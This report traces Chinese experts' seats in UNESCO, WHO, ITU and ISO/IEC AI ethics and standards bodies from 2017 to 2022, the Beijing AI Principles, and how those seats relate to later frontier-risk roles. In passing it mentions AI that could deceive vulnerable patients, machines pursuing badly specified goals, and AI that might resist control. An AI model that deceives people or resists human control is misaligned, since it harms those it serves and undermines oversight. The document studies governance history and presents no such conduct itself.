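# Chinese experts in multilateral AI ethics bodies before 2023, and what their seats led to

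## The international bodies, the kinds of seat, and how standing can be tested

Between 2017 and 2022, international organisations wrote the first widely shared principles and standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and Chinese scholars, executives and engineers took part in several of these efforts. Some helped draft the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence ("the Recommendation") for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, whose member states adopted it in November 2021. Others advised the World Health Organization (WHO), or appeared at AI for Good, the summit that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, has run since 2017. Engineers worked in SC 42, the joint AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC.

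From 2023, a different set of meetings, panels and reports dealt with a narrower subject, frontier risk, meaning the risk of very large harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including loss of human control. Several of the same Chinese experts took part. Did their earlier seats lead to these roles, or would they have been involved anyway?

In this report, an expert seat is a named person's place in an international body's drafting, advisory or standards group. A person has standing when people abroad know and trust them enough to invite, quote or nominate them. Reputation in general is hard to observe, so the report uses invitations and appointments to measure standing.

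### What the bodies produce

Principles are the loosest kind of text. They state aims, such as fairness, transparency and human control, and leave the means to whoever signs. In June 2019, the trade and digital ministers of the G20, the group of large economies, adopted AI principles that their statement describes as "non-binding".

A recommendation involves slightly more formal procedure. Under UNESCO's *Rules of Procedure concerning recommendations to Member States and international conventions*, a recommendation sets out principles and norms and invites states to take whatever legislative or other steps they need to apply them. The General Conference, the assembly of member states, can pass one by a simple majority, while a convention, which states go on to ratify, needs two thirds. Member states are then supposed to put a recommendation before their national authorities and report back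 on what they have done, but they face no penalty if they do nothing. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* gives the usual reading, which is that recommendations are not binding but states have a political and moral obligation to carry them out. A document's label alone does not reliably show its formal status, since the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market democracies, are also part of a formal "recommendation".

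Technical standards set out vocabularies, test methods and management procedures. Companies adopt them voluntarily unless a law, public tender or contract requires compliance. A standard can then have more practical force than a declaration of principles.

### Who fills a seat, and for whom the holder speaks

An expert who sits in a personal capacity does not speak for a government, but a government may still have chosen or suggested that expert. An edition of UNESCO's meeting regulations that predates its work on AI sets out the procedure for expert committees. The Director-General, who heads the organisation, appoints the members individually or invites governments to do so. Before choosing, the Director-General may consult governments or the National Commissions, which connect each country's institutions with UNESCO, and may ask them for names. Experts whom governments select serve on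 the same terms as the others and do not count as government representatives. The committee's report goes to the Director-General, who decides how to use it.

Other organisations have similar rules. WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees*, for example, forbid members to request or receive instructions from any government. Experts in standards organisations have closer ties to their countries. Under the current ISO/IEC directives (2026), the national standards bodies that participate fully in a committee appoint experts to its working groups, as do some liaison organisations. These experts "act in a personal capacity", but the directives recommend that they keep in close contact with the body that appointed them and tell it how opinion in the group is changing. A Chinese engineer in an ISO/IEC working group has therefore normally been selected at home.

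A government's nominee is someone a state names to a seat that the organisers have reserved for it. The panel attached to the international scientific report on AI safety, which followed the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, worked this way. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists each invited country separately, with Yi Zeng as the nominee for China. The nominees' duties included promoting the report's findings in their own countries.

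Members of a national delegation are the most closely tied to their government, because they negotiate on its behalf and under its instructions. Both independent experts and national delegations worked on the Recommendation. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, the Ad Hoc Expert Group, in March 2020 to write a first draft. Governments then negotiated the text, with around 300 participants attending for 102 member states and 49 observers.

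One person can hold more than one kind of seat. In ISO and IEC, an engineer may sit in a working group as an individual expert and then attend the parent committee as an accredited delegate, bound to the national position.

### Which forums were open to China

China is a member of UNESCO, WHO and the ITU, and it takes part in ISO and IEC through its national standards body. The IEEE, a large engineers' association based in the United States, also writes standards and admits people as individuals. China belongs to the G20 too, but it had less opportunity to shape AI principles there than membership suggests. The G20 (2019) statement came out of a meeting of trade and digital ministers from all members in Tsukuba, Japan, where AI was on a G20 agenda for the first time. The Japan Times (2019) reported that the ministers were to consider guidelines which the OECD's 36 members and six other countries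 had adopted the month before, and that China and Russia had not signed them. The ministers endorsed principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI", so China accepted a text that others had written.

The OECD's published list of the expert group that prepared its principles contains 55 members and 17 further contributors, none of them listed under China or a Chinese institution. The list gives affiliations, not nationalities, and two contributors have no affiliation. The OECD's membership rules cannot be the whole reason for China's absence, because Russia, which is not a member, had two people in the group, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, also non-members, had one each. China also had some connection to the OECD. Business at OECD's *China Expert Group* dates China's treatment as a "key partner", with dialogue in selected areas, to a 2007 resolution. The current nomination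 rules, in the OECD's *About AIGO*, allow both member and partner countries to propose experts, and the secretariat can add others. The OECD was therefore mostly, but not completely, closed to China. The list does not show whether any Chinese expert declined an invitation.

China's exclusion was plainer in the Global Partnership on AI, an international body for joint work on responsible AI. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set it up with partner countries in June 2020. The fifteen founders, including India, Mexico and Singapore, declared in the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that they would support AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values". The United States had at first stayed out. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) reported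 that the country joined partly to check Chinese influence, and that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused China of "twisting technology" against civil liberties.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, began preparing an AI treaty in a committee called CAHAI. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) lists 47 member states, whose governments designated the representatives, and six observer states: Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. For the successor committee, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists fourteen observers, including Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana, but neither list includes China.

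This left Chinese scholars of AI ethics with few bodies to join. The G20's seats were for ministers, and standards committees mainly wanted engineers and company staff with time for detailed drafting. The UN agencies had China as a member and offered seats to individual experts on ethics and policy. They also had a reason to look for candidates in China, which a forum of "like-minded" states did not. UNESCO, for example, chose its 24 drafters for geographical balance across all its regions. UN bodies became the main official route abroad, though there were also private ones. In 2019, the investment firm of the Chinese AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee announced that he would co-chair the AI Council of the World Economic Forum, the foundation that runs the Davos meetings (Sinovation Ventures, 2019).

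### The people, and their committee at home

Seven people recur in this history. Chinese names put the family name first, so Zeng Yi is the same man as the "Yi Zeng" in English-language lists.

- Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where he works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics.
- Xue Lan is a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and an adviser to the government on AI.
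- Gong Ke, an engineer and former president of Nankai University, headed the World Federation of Engineering Organizations from 2019 to 2022.
- Zhao Houlin was Secretary-General of the ITU from 2015 to 2022.
- Jack Ma co-founded the e-commerce company Alibaba.
- Zhang Linghan is a professor of law at the China University of Political Science and Law.
- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, in 2000.

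Xue and Zeng also served together at home on the National Governance Committee, an expert committee on AI governance that China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up in March 2019. Xue chaired it, and Zeng was among its seven members. The others came from three universities and two companies, JD.com and Megvii. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the roster and the eight principles for "responsible AI" that the committee issued that June. The committee's tasks included recommending policy and finding areas for international cooperation, so international work was to some degree part of the job.

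### Four explanations of later standing

The simplest account is that the seats gave these experts their standing. A person who works in a UN drafting group becomes known to foreign officials and scholars, gains a title that anyone can check, and learns the habits of multilateral drafting. On this account, when governments and institutes began looking for Chinese experts to speak about frontier AI risk in 2023, they turned to people they had already met or could easily look up.

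Rank at home could produce the same pattern even if the seat had no effect. If the Chinese authorities suggest, or at least approve, the people who go abroad, and foreign hosts want guests who can carry a message back to Beijing, then trusted advisers would receive both the UN seat in 2020 and the summit invitation in 2023. Xue fits this account well. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, places him on the body of state AI advisers that first met in November 2017, well before the National Governance Committee existed.

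A third possibility is direct contact. A small community of researchers, many of them in Britain and the United States, had worked on catastrophic AI risk for years before governments took up the subject. Its members were involved in many of the later meetings and may simply have invited the Chinese colleagues they knew. The last possibility is fame. A Turing Award winner or the owner of a very large company is worth inviting, whatever committees he or she has sat on.

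These accounts overlap in real lives, most of all in Zeng's, and three sorts of evidence can help to separate them.

The order of events is the easiest to establish, because Zeng's research group lists his appointments by year in BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*. In 2018 he joined the advisory board of a University of Cambridge project on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and its risks. He joined the National Governance Committee and the WHO expert group in 2019, and UNESCO's expert group in 2020. His tie with risk researchers is therefore older than either UN seat. This is evidence against the idea that the seats first made him known abroad, but it does not rule it out, because all of these posts precede 2023 and any of them could have prompted a later invitation. Zeng also became a consultation expert to China's National Commission for UNESCO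 in 2020, and the list does not show whether this came before his seat in UNESCO's expert group. The order is of interest because a national commission is among the bodies that UNESCO's Director-General may ask for candidates.

Standing can also be tested by the credentials that hosts cite when they invite someone. If seats matter, hosts ought to mention them. *Yi Zeng* (2025), a participant page for the Singapore Conference on AI, names the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which he joined in 2023, and the UNESCO and WHO groups, but it lists them after his posts at Chinese institutes and on the National Governance Committee. An earlier profile at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence mixes domestic and UN titles similarly. Participants often supply such biographies themselves, so the pages are better evidence of what Zeng thinks will impress than of why anyone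 invited him. A letter of invitation or an organiser's account of the choice would be stronger evidence, but such documents are rarely public.

Cases where seats and later standing don't match are more informative. If a seat creates standing, most people who held one should reappear after 2022, so a seat-holder who drops out of view counts against the claim. So does someone whom hosts invited without an earlier seat, and that person's other assets may explain the invitation. Hosts could have reasons to invite Yao, for example, that have nothing to do with a UN committee. The National Governance Committee can help test whether domestic rank explains the invitations, because its seven members held the same domestic appointment but only some also held UN seats. If the members without seats received as many invitations abroad as Zeng and Xue, rank would look like a sufficient explanation.

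None of this amounts to a controlled test, because the number of people is small and an invitation that someone declined, or that an employer or ministry did not permit, usually leaves no public trace. When Beijing nominates someone to a seat reserved for China, the choice is evidence that Beijing trusts that person, but only indirect evidence of their standing abroad. An appointment in a personal capacity by an outside body is better evidence of that standing, though still imperfect. The United Nations announced that the 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI would serve in their personal capacity and had come from more than 2,600 candidates after review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. However, the General Assembly, where governments vote, made the final appointments.

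## The first seats: AI for Good, the UN digital panel and the Beijing principles, 2017 to 2019

The ITU held the first AI for Good summit, the earliest of these forums, in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017. An invitation to speak or join a panel was evidence of a person's standing abroad, but it was not an appointment to an expert seat. The speakers had no text to draft and no body to advise.

The ITU ran the summit with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American organisation that runs prize competitions for inventors, and in partnership with twenty UN agencies. About 500 people came. According to the official record, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), the aim was to speed up the use of AI on the problems in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as poverty, hunger and ill health. Plenary speeches alternated with sixteen "breakthrough groups", each on one subject, such as smart cities or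 disaster relief. A UN agency or an invited expert usually led each group, a panel discussed the subject for ninety minutes, and a rapporteur took its proposals back to the full meeting. The organisers wrote up the discussions themselves, so no government had to agree to the wording.

The summit also aimed to connect "AI innovators with problem owners", according to *AI for Good Global Summit* (2019), a notice from UN-SPIDER, the UN's programme for satellite data in disasters. In 2020 the summit became a year-round online programme. Zhao Houlin announced a series of webinars on uses of AI in health care, transport, food supply and the response to COVID-19 in his editorial for ITU News Magazine's *AI for Good* (2020).

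### Zhao Houlin and the Chinese speakers

Zhao gave the welcome address in 2017 and spoke again at the close. He is Chinese, but he attended as head of the ITU, a UN agency. Its member states elect the Secretary-General, and its constitution forbids the holder to take instructions from any government. Zhao could decide to hold a summit on AI, but in a 2018 ITU statement he called it a "neutral platform", which would have been hard to maintain if he had used it to promote Chinese positions. A scholar such as Xue Lan, by contrast, is free to argue for his own ideas when he advises an organisation or speaks at its meetings, but he does not control its staff or agenda.

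Margaret Chan, who comes from Hong Kong, was in much the same position as Director-General of the WHO. IP-Watch's *Summit* reported from the opening day that she urged caution about AI in medicine. She pointed out that health facilities in many countries lacked electricity or running water, and that mining large amounts of medical data endangered patients' privacy. These were a health agency's concerns, so her speech should not be counted as a Chinese contribution to AI ethics.

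Zhao's position may still have helped Chinese experts to get invitations. According to a 2017 Chinese article, republished by Tencent Cloud as *来自于ITU秘书长赵厚麟先生的感谢信* ("A letter of thanks from ITU Secretary-General Mr Zhao Houlin"), the ITU and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both asked Xu Guibao, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, to help organise a group of Chinese experts from universities, research institutes and companies. Zhao wrote to thank him a week after the summit. The article names no other member of the group. According to the article, foreign colleagues widely recognised the Chinese experts' ability, but a Chinese account could be expected to make that claim. The joint request shows that, for at least some of these experts, selection at home and invitation from abroad were parts of the same process, so an appearance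 in Geneva is poor evidence that foreigners had found them independently.

ITU's programme, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), which has the same title as the report, names only three speakers from institutions in mainland China among scores of others. Zhang Hongjiang, who headed a research centre at the internet company ByteDance, spoke in the group on privacy and security. Xu was on a panel about how governments and industries were approaching AI and, according to the Chinese article, gave a talk on AI policy and development in China.

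Xue, then dean of Tsinghua's school of public policy, joined a plenary panel on a roadmap for cooperation. He said many overlapping regimes already applied to AI and called for a "global knowledge alliance", so that people would at least have a clear sense of where the technology stood. ITU's report covers the idea in one sentence. The summit had no procedure for adopting proposals, and Xue had no later meeting at which to press his. His posts on national AI committees cannot explain the invitation, because the panel took place five months before the first meeting of the state AI advisory committee on which he sat and almost two years before he chaired the National Governance Committee. He did already hold a senior post, as dean of a leading school at one of China's most prestigious universities.

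One Chinese scholar, Liu Zhe, a professor of philosophy at Peking University, clearly came to the second summit, in May 2018, by another route. In the live transcript, ITU's *Building Trust for Beneficial AI* (2018), he thanks the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price for inviting him. Price was one of the leaders of a joint team from two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER's *UN Conference* (2018) records that the team led one of the summit's four tracks, on trust in AI. Liu was directing a national white paper on standards for robots at the time, but he told the audience that he was not speaking for the government.

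Liu discussed excessive trust in AI and robots. He said he had seen little distrust of them in China and a good deal of enthusiasm. He cited an early fatal Tesla crash in China, in January 2016, after which the victim's father said people had trusted the technology too much. Popular culture in China and Japan had long presented robots as friendly companions, and Liu thought this increased the danger. He also questioned whether "trust" was the right concept, since it belongs to relations between people. A patient who prefers a care robot to human company may be treating a machine as a person, and this deception grows stronger as the robot performs better.

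A professor from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology objected that nobody needed to trust an AI system, because engineers could measure its accuracy and users could demand the figures. Liu, a Chinese philosopher whom an existential-risk centre had helped bring to the UN summit, replied that a robot in an intimate relationship with a vulnerable patient could deceive even if nobody had programmed it to. He spoke about the technology of the near future, and *Building trust for beneficial AI* (2018), Digital Watch's short report of the session, also highlighted his warning against basing the discussion on science fiction.

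Others came from business and public life. ITU (2018) lists the first Chinese woman in space and David Li, the founder of an innovation laboratory in Shenzhen, among its speakers. For the following year, ITU (2019) announced more than 300 confirmed speakers, including Yan Huang, a director of AI innovation at the search company Baidu.

In October 2019 the ITU's deputy head, Malcolm Johnson, spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in eastern China. He urged more Chinese companies to attend the next summit because it was "important for China to have a voice on this platform" (Johnson 2019, in *WIC2019*). The ITU was still recruiting after three summits, so having a Chinese Secretary-General had probably not been enough to bring in a large Chinese contingent. Johnson was more satisfied with the ITU's technical work, where a new group on testing AI for self-driving cars had received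 strong Chinese backing.

### Long-term risk at the summits

The 2017 programme contains no session on long-term or catastrophic risk, although several people who worked on the subject were there. Anders Sandberg worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied such risks, but the organisers put him in the plenary on poverty reduction. He talked there about how software that reads text aloud could help people who cannot read. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came closest to discussing what people now call frontier risk. He cited King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally. Russell argued that a very capable machine will carry out the purpose people give it, and that people have a long history of specifying their purposes badly.

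Some of the scientists present thought that such machines were remote. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who later became one of the best-known researchers warning about frontier risk, said in 2017 that human-level AI was "very, very far" away. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher based in Switzerland, expected robots to outsmart people eventually but was relaxed about it, and suggested that people could educate robots through reward and punishment. The most drastic warning in ITU's report came from Joseph Konstan, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, who said that autonomous weapons could annihilate humanity within minutes.

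The later agendas were similar in this respect. The three themes of the 2018 trust track were trust between developers and the communities they serve, trust among developers in different countries, and the reliability of AI systems. For 2019 the ITU announced sessions on education, health, equality, space and transport, along with debates on AI's "unintended consequences". Catastrophic risk was not among the announced themes, although the speakers that year included Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that machines will surpass human intelligence.

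The summits put Chinese experts in the same rooms as people who later mattered in frontier-risk diplomacy. For instance, Xue and Russell took part in the same plenary in 2017. They could have become acquainted there, but a shared session does not show that they did, and Xue spoke about the lack of shared knowledge, not loss of control.

### Jack Ma, Kai-Fu Lee and Gong Ke

At the opening in 2017, Zhao mentioned that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed a special advisory committee on AI. In July 2018, Guterres convened a body with a wider remit, the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, to suggest how governments, companies and civil society could work together on digital technology in general. Jack Ma co-chaired it with Melinda Gates, co-founder of a large American charitable foundation. According to a UN text in the Cyber Policy Portal, its 20 members served in their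 personal capacities.

The panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019. The United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations* summarises it as a call for greater cooperation, so that everyone benefits from digital technology while harms are kept small. One of the panel's recommendations dealt with AI. The panel wanted designers to build autonomous systems whose decisions people can explain, with humans accountable for their use, and it proposed audits and certification to check compliance. It also held that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. The recommendation covered systems already in use or close to it and did not address artificial general intelligence.

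A World Politics Review commentary predicted that the report's findings would "fall on deaf ears" because countries were increasingly divided over digital innovation and openness. The panel could only make recommendations, and its work ended when it delivered the report.

Ma's seat was the most prominent that any Chinese person held in these bodies, and the obvious explanation is his fame. He was known for building Alibaba, not for scholarship on AI or its ethics. The seat gave him no continuing position, so his case helps test whether co-chairing a UN panel was enough to give someone standing on AI. If it was, he should be among the first people hosts invited to talk about frontier risk after 2022.

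Kai-Fu Lee, co-chair of the World Economic Forum's AI Council from 2019, was famous and had access to officials. The Forum is private and did not need a government to nominate him. He was not a member of the National Governance Committee, but New America notes that he reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. His influence at home and his post abroad therefore developed in parallel, and neither depended on a UN seat.

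Gong Ke rose through university administration. Besides his time at Nankai, the World Economic Forum profile *Gong Ke* lists the presidency of Tianjin University and a vice-presidency of Tsinghua. He also served on the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board and directs an institute at Nankai that studies China's AI strategy. In 2019 he became president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, an association of national engineering bodies. Its president speaks for a profession, and the post gave Gong regular dealings with UN agencies without making him an international official or a delegate of China. He got it after a long career at the top of Chinese universities, so his case fits the explanation based on domestic rank at least as well as the one based on earlier international seats.

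### The Beijing AI Principles

While these people took part in bodies that others had set up, Zeng Yi helped to write a text in Beijing and offer it to foreigners. He had prepared by studying existing principles. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared the sets issued by research institutes, governments and companies, and found that they differed in coverage and emphasis. The three presented the paper at an American workshop on AI safety, so Zeng was in contact with that research community before he drafted anything for Beijing.

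The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the principles on 25 May 2019 (some accounts give 28 May). The academy has close ties to the state, though it is not a ministry. According to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), the city's science commission and the government of Haidian district set it up, with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology, universities and companies. Zeng directed its research centre on AI ethics and was the lead drafter of the principles. Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the text, including the Institute of Automation, where Zeng worked. Press reports often named Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers too, but *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes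 them as members of an industry league that took part, which is a looser commitment than a signature from each company.

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) consist of fifteen short items, seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Much of the content, such as fairness, transparency, privacy and informed consent, also appears in other countries' lists. The preamble includes the phrase "community of common destiny", which is standard in Chinese foreign policy. One item on governance calls for cooperation across regions and disciplines to avoid a "malicious AI race".

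The last item, on long-term planning, is the most relevant to what came later. It encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence", meaning enhanced intelligence, AI as versatile as a person, and AI far more capable than any person. It also recommends considering "strategic designs" so that AI always remains beneficial to society and nature. The clause includes no description of what might go wrong and no request for developers to hold anything back. Still, China's leading universities had endorsed the view that superintelligence deserves study as a risk four years before governments began to hold summits on the subject.

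The G20 principles that ministers endorsed in June 2019 cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, security and accountability, but do not mention general or superhuman AI. Within a few weeks of the Beijing principles' release, China had accepted an intergovernmental text with no equivalent of their long-term clause.

### How foreigners received the principles, and whether they helped Zeng

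Zeng told Xinhua that the Beijing principles reflected a willingness to start a dialogue with the rest of the world, and some of the response was welcoming. Johnson, whose organisation holds the AI for Good summit, used the text in his Wuzhen speech as his example of ethical standards for AI and noted that its first principle was to "Do Good". *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), a note from the international law firm CMS, found that the principles appeared consistent with those that Western companies and governments promoted.

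*Beijing AI Principles* (2019), published by TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, found the principles "bland and unsurprising" on the surface but argued that they moved the global discussion forward. It judged them a step in the right direction but not enough. The text of the principles supports that reservation. It says that developers should "sufficiently" respect human privacy, freedom and rights, without indicating how much is sufficient, and it creates no body to check what the endorsers do. One item asks for more detailed guidelines later.

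People concerned about AI risk also noticed the principles. Someone posted the Xinhua report on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, under the title *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*. A commenter cautioned that "Beijing" here meant a group of institutes and companies mostly located there, not the national government. The commenter was right, so the long-term clause is only limited evidence of official policy.

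Of Zeng's seats, the Beijing principles are most likely to have helped him win the one at UNESCO, because the Director-General chose her experts in March 2020, ten months after the principles were released. By then at least one senior UN official, Johnson, had praised the principles in public, though Johnson credited the academy and its partners and did not name Zeng. Zeng had joined the Cambridge advisory board in 2018 and the National Governance Committee in March 2019, before the release. His WHO appointment dates from the same year as the principles, but it is unclear which came first. The academy also gave him a place to meet other experts. Its 2019 conference attracted 1,500 people, including more than 100 leading experts from China and six other countries, according to ChinAI.

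Biographies of Zeng published abroad give the idea little support. A profile from GESDA, a Swiss foundation for science diplomacy, lists his seats at UNESCO and the WHO and his membership of the national committee, but not the Beijing principles. The Singapore Conference on AI page of 2025 omits them too. These omissions are weak evidence, since short biographies usually list posts rather than documents, and the GESDA profile includes his directorship at the academy that released the principles. The principles may have mattered mostly as proof that he could lead a drafting effort and get large institutions to agree on a text, a useful skill for a member of a drafting group.

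Zeng kept using the Beijing label. His slides for a European ethics forum in November 2020 (Zeng, 2020) present a second set of Beijing principles, on AI for children. They also show a UN under-secretary-general, Fabrizio Hochschild, at the launch of a think tank on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals. UNESCO had appointed Zeng eight months before the forum, so the slides are evidence of the contacts he had by November 2020 but don't establish how he was chosen.

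## Technical standards committees, 2018 to 2022

The Beijing principles left more detailed guidelines for later. Technical standards committees mainly work on that kind of detail, and Chinese officials and engineers had been doing so in SC 42 since April 2018, a year before Zeng's text came out. The work took years, attracted little publicity and typically produced an unsigned document on a subject such as data quality.

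### How ISO and IEC write a standard

SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee through which ISO and IEC produce standards for information technology. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the Standardization Administration of China. "Participating" members vote on drafts, while "observing" members mainly follow the work and comment. A new international standard normally goes through five stages:

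1. A national body proposes a document. The participating members vote on whether to start, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of them must promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a first draft. Its convenor runs the meetings, and a project editor keeps the text and enters the changes that the group agrees on.
3. The national bodies receive this text as a committee draft and send in comments. The working group answers them one by one, and a disputed text may go round again.
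4. The national bodies vote on a draft international standard, with one vote per country. It passes if two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes cast are against.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, sometimes after a final yes-or-no ballot.

Technical reports, which give information but set no requirements, need only a simple majority. China had one vote among SC 42's 35 participating members in 2022. If all of them voted, a draft standard needed 24 votes to pass.

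A single expert has the most influence early in the drafting of a standard. Sheehan and Feldgoise point out in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) that the people who produce early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final text. A good draft takes a lot of work, so an expert whose employer or government pays for that time has an advantage. The editor has some discretion over wording, and the convenor judges when the group has reached consensus, which in ISO and IEC means that no important party maintains its opposition, not that everyone agrees. By the time of the ballots, governments and companies in dozens of countries have read the text, and one person can do little to change it. The whole process commonly takes eighteen months to three years, sometimes longer.

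### The Beijing meeting and the chair from Huawei

At a meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017, JTC 1 decided to set up SC 42. According to *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018), countries competed hard to provide the secretariat, which manages the committee's work and has considerable influence over it. ANSI won. The paper describes two other decisions as "a consolation of sorts to China": holding the first meeting in Beijing, and appointing Wael William Diab, a senior director at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, as chair.

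Diab, the committee's chair, was an American nominee with a Chinese employer. The committee's plans record him under the American national body. An interview in Robotics and Automation News (2018), from just after the first meeting, gives his post at Huawei. Slides from JSA, the Japanese standards association, which list the committee's meetings up to April 2022, describe him as being from Huawei in the United States. A chair runs the plenary meetings and guides the programme of work, so Huawei had a well-informed employee at the centre of the committee. But ISO and IEC require chairs to set national positions aside, and Diab did not hold China's vote, so he should not count as a Chinese expert.

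The first meeting took place from 18 to 20 April 2018. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, coordinated a large Chinese delegation led by a CESI vice-president. The delegation included people from Huawei, Tencent, the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek, several universities, and Zeng's Institute of Automation. They presented a white paper on AI standards that CESI had prepared with some thirty companies and academic organisations. It listed 23 standards that China urgently needed and set out four ethical principles, including transparency and liability. Ding and colleagues noticed that no civil-society group had contributed to it.

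The Chinese delegates also proposed work on neural network representation, model compression and "knowledge maps". The committee set up one working group and three study groups, and a CESI official became convenor of the study group on computational approaches. Ding and colleagues call him Liu Yuli, but he is Liu Tangli in the committee's records. A Chinese article that Ding and colleagues quote presented the post as a gain for China's "right to speak", the official term for having a say in international rules.

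In Beijing the committee also passed a resolution to include societal concerns in its programme, and ISO's management board approved it. Ding and colleagues thought this wide scope and China's strong start could let Chinese participants influence ethical and social norms.

### Who led what in SC 42

The posts that followed went to experts from outside China. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020), an Irish convenor led the working group on trustworthiness and a Swedish editor was in charge of the report on ethical and societal concerns. When that report came out in August 2022, its scope note said the report did not advocate any specific set of values. The editor of ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that lets companies seek certification for how they manage AI, came from Canada.

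China's study group became a full working group, WG 5, in April 2019. It deals with the computational side of AI, such as how to compare the performance of different methods. Liu Tangli remained convenor until April 2022, when Sun Ning, who had been the group's secretary, took over. The convenorship was the only one of nine listed officer posts held by someone from China in 2020. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022) lists eleven posts, and the convenorship was still the only one held by someone from China.

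Project editors give a fuller picture. In 2020, four of the 21 documents listed had an editor from China, and in 2022 it was five of 29. Six documents appear in the two lists together:

| Document | Subject | Editor from China |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24372 | Overview of computational approaches | Ma Wanzhong |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things | Meng Lingzhong, with an American co-editor |
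| ISO/IEC 5392 | Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | Li Ruiqi |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Process for managing data quality | Ma Wanzhong |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Cao Xiaoqi |
| ISO/IEC TR 17903 | Computing devices for machine learning | Cao Xiaoqi |

Four of the six documents belonged to WG 5. The document on controllability, the closest of the six to frontier risk, came under the Irish-led group on trustworthiness. It concerns how an operator can observe an automated system's state and take over control from it. It treats this as an engineering question about systems already in use or close to it, and does not deal with AI that might resist control. Even so, a Chinese editor was working on human control of AI in an international committee before the first summits on frontier risk.

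These figures cover only leadership, but ordinary members of a working group can also change a text. The plans do not break down the committee's experts by country. Attendance at China's "mirror committee", which prepares the country's positions at home, gives some indication of how many people it could draw on. The mirror committee started work in August 2020 with CESI as its secretariat. SESEC (2020), a European project that follows standardisation in China, reported that more than 70 experts attended the mirror committee's first meeting in Beijing and another 300 joined online. The international committee's virtual meetings that year drew about 220 people across all countries.

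### Facial recognition at the ITU

The ITU also writes standards, separately from its AI for Good summits, and its procedures suit companies that want to move quickly. Companies can join its standards arm, ITU-T, and submit proposals directly to study groups made up of governments and firms. Most technical standards pass without a formal vote if the study group agrees and nobody raises a serious objection during a short comment period. Texts with regulatory or policy implications go through a slower procedure, in which member states decide.

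In early December 2019, the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, from leaked ITU documents, that the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, the security-camera company Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom were among the firms proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. According to the newspaper, the companies wanted to open up markets in the developing world. African, Middle Eastern and Asian states commonly adopt ITU standards as policy, and China had agreed to supply some of them with infrastructure and surveillance technology under its overseas building programme, the Belt and Road Initiative.

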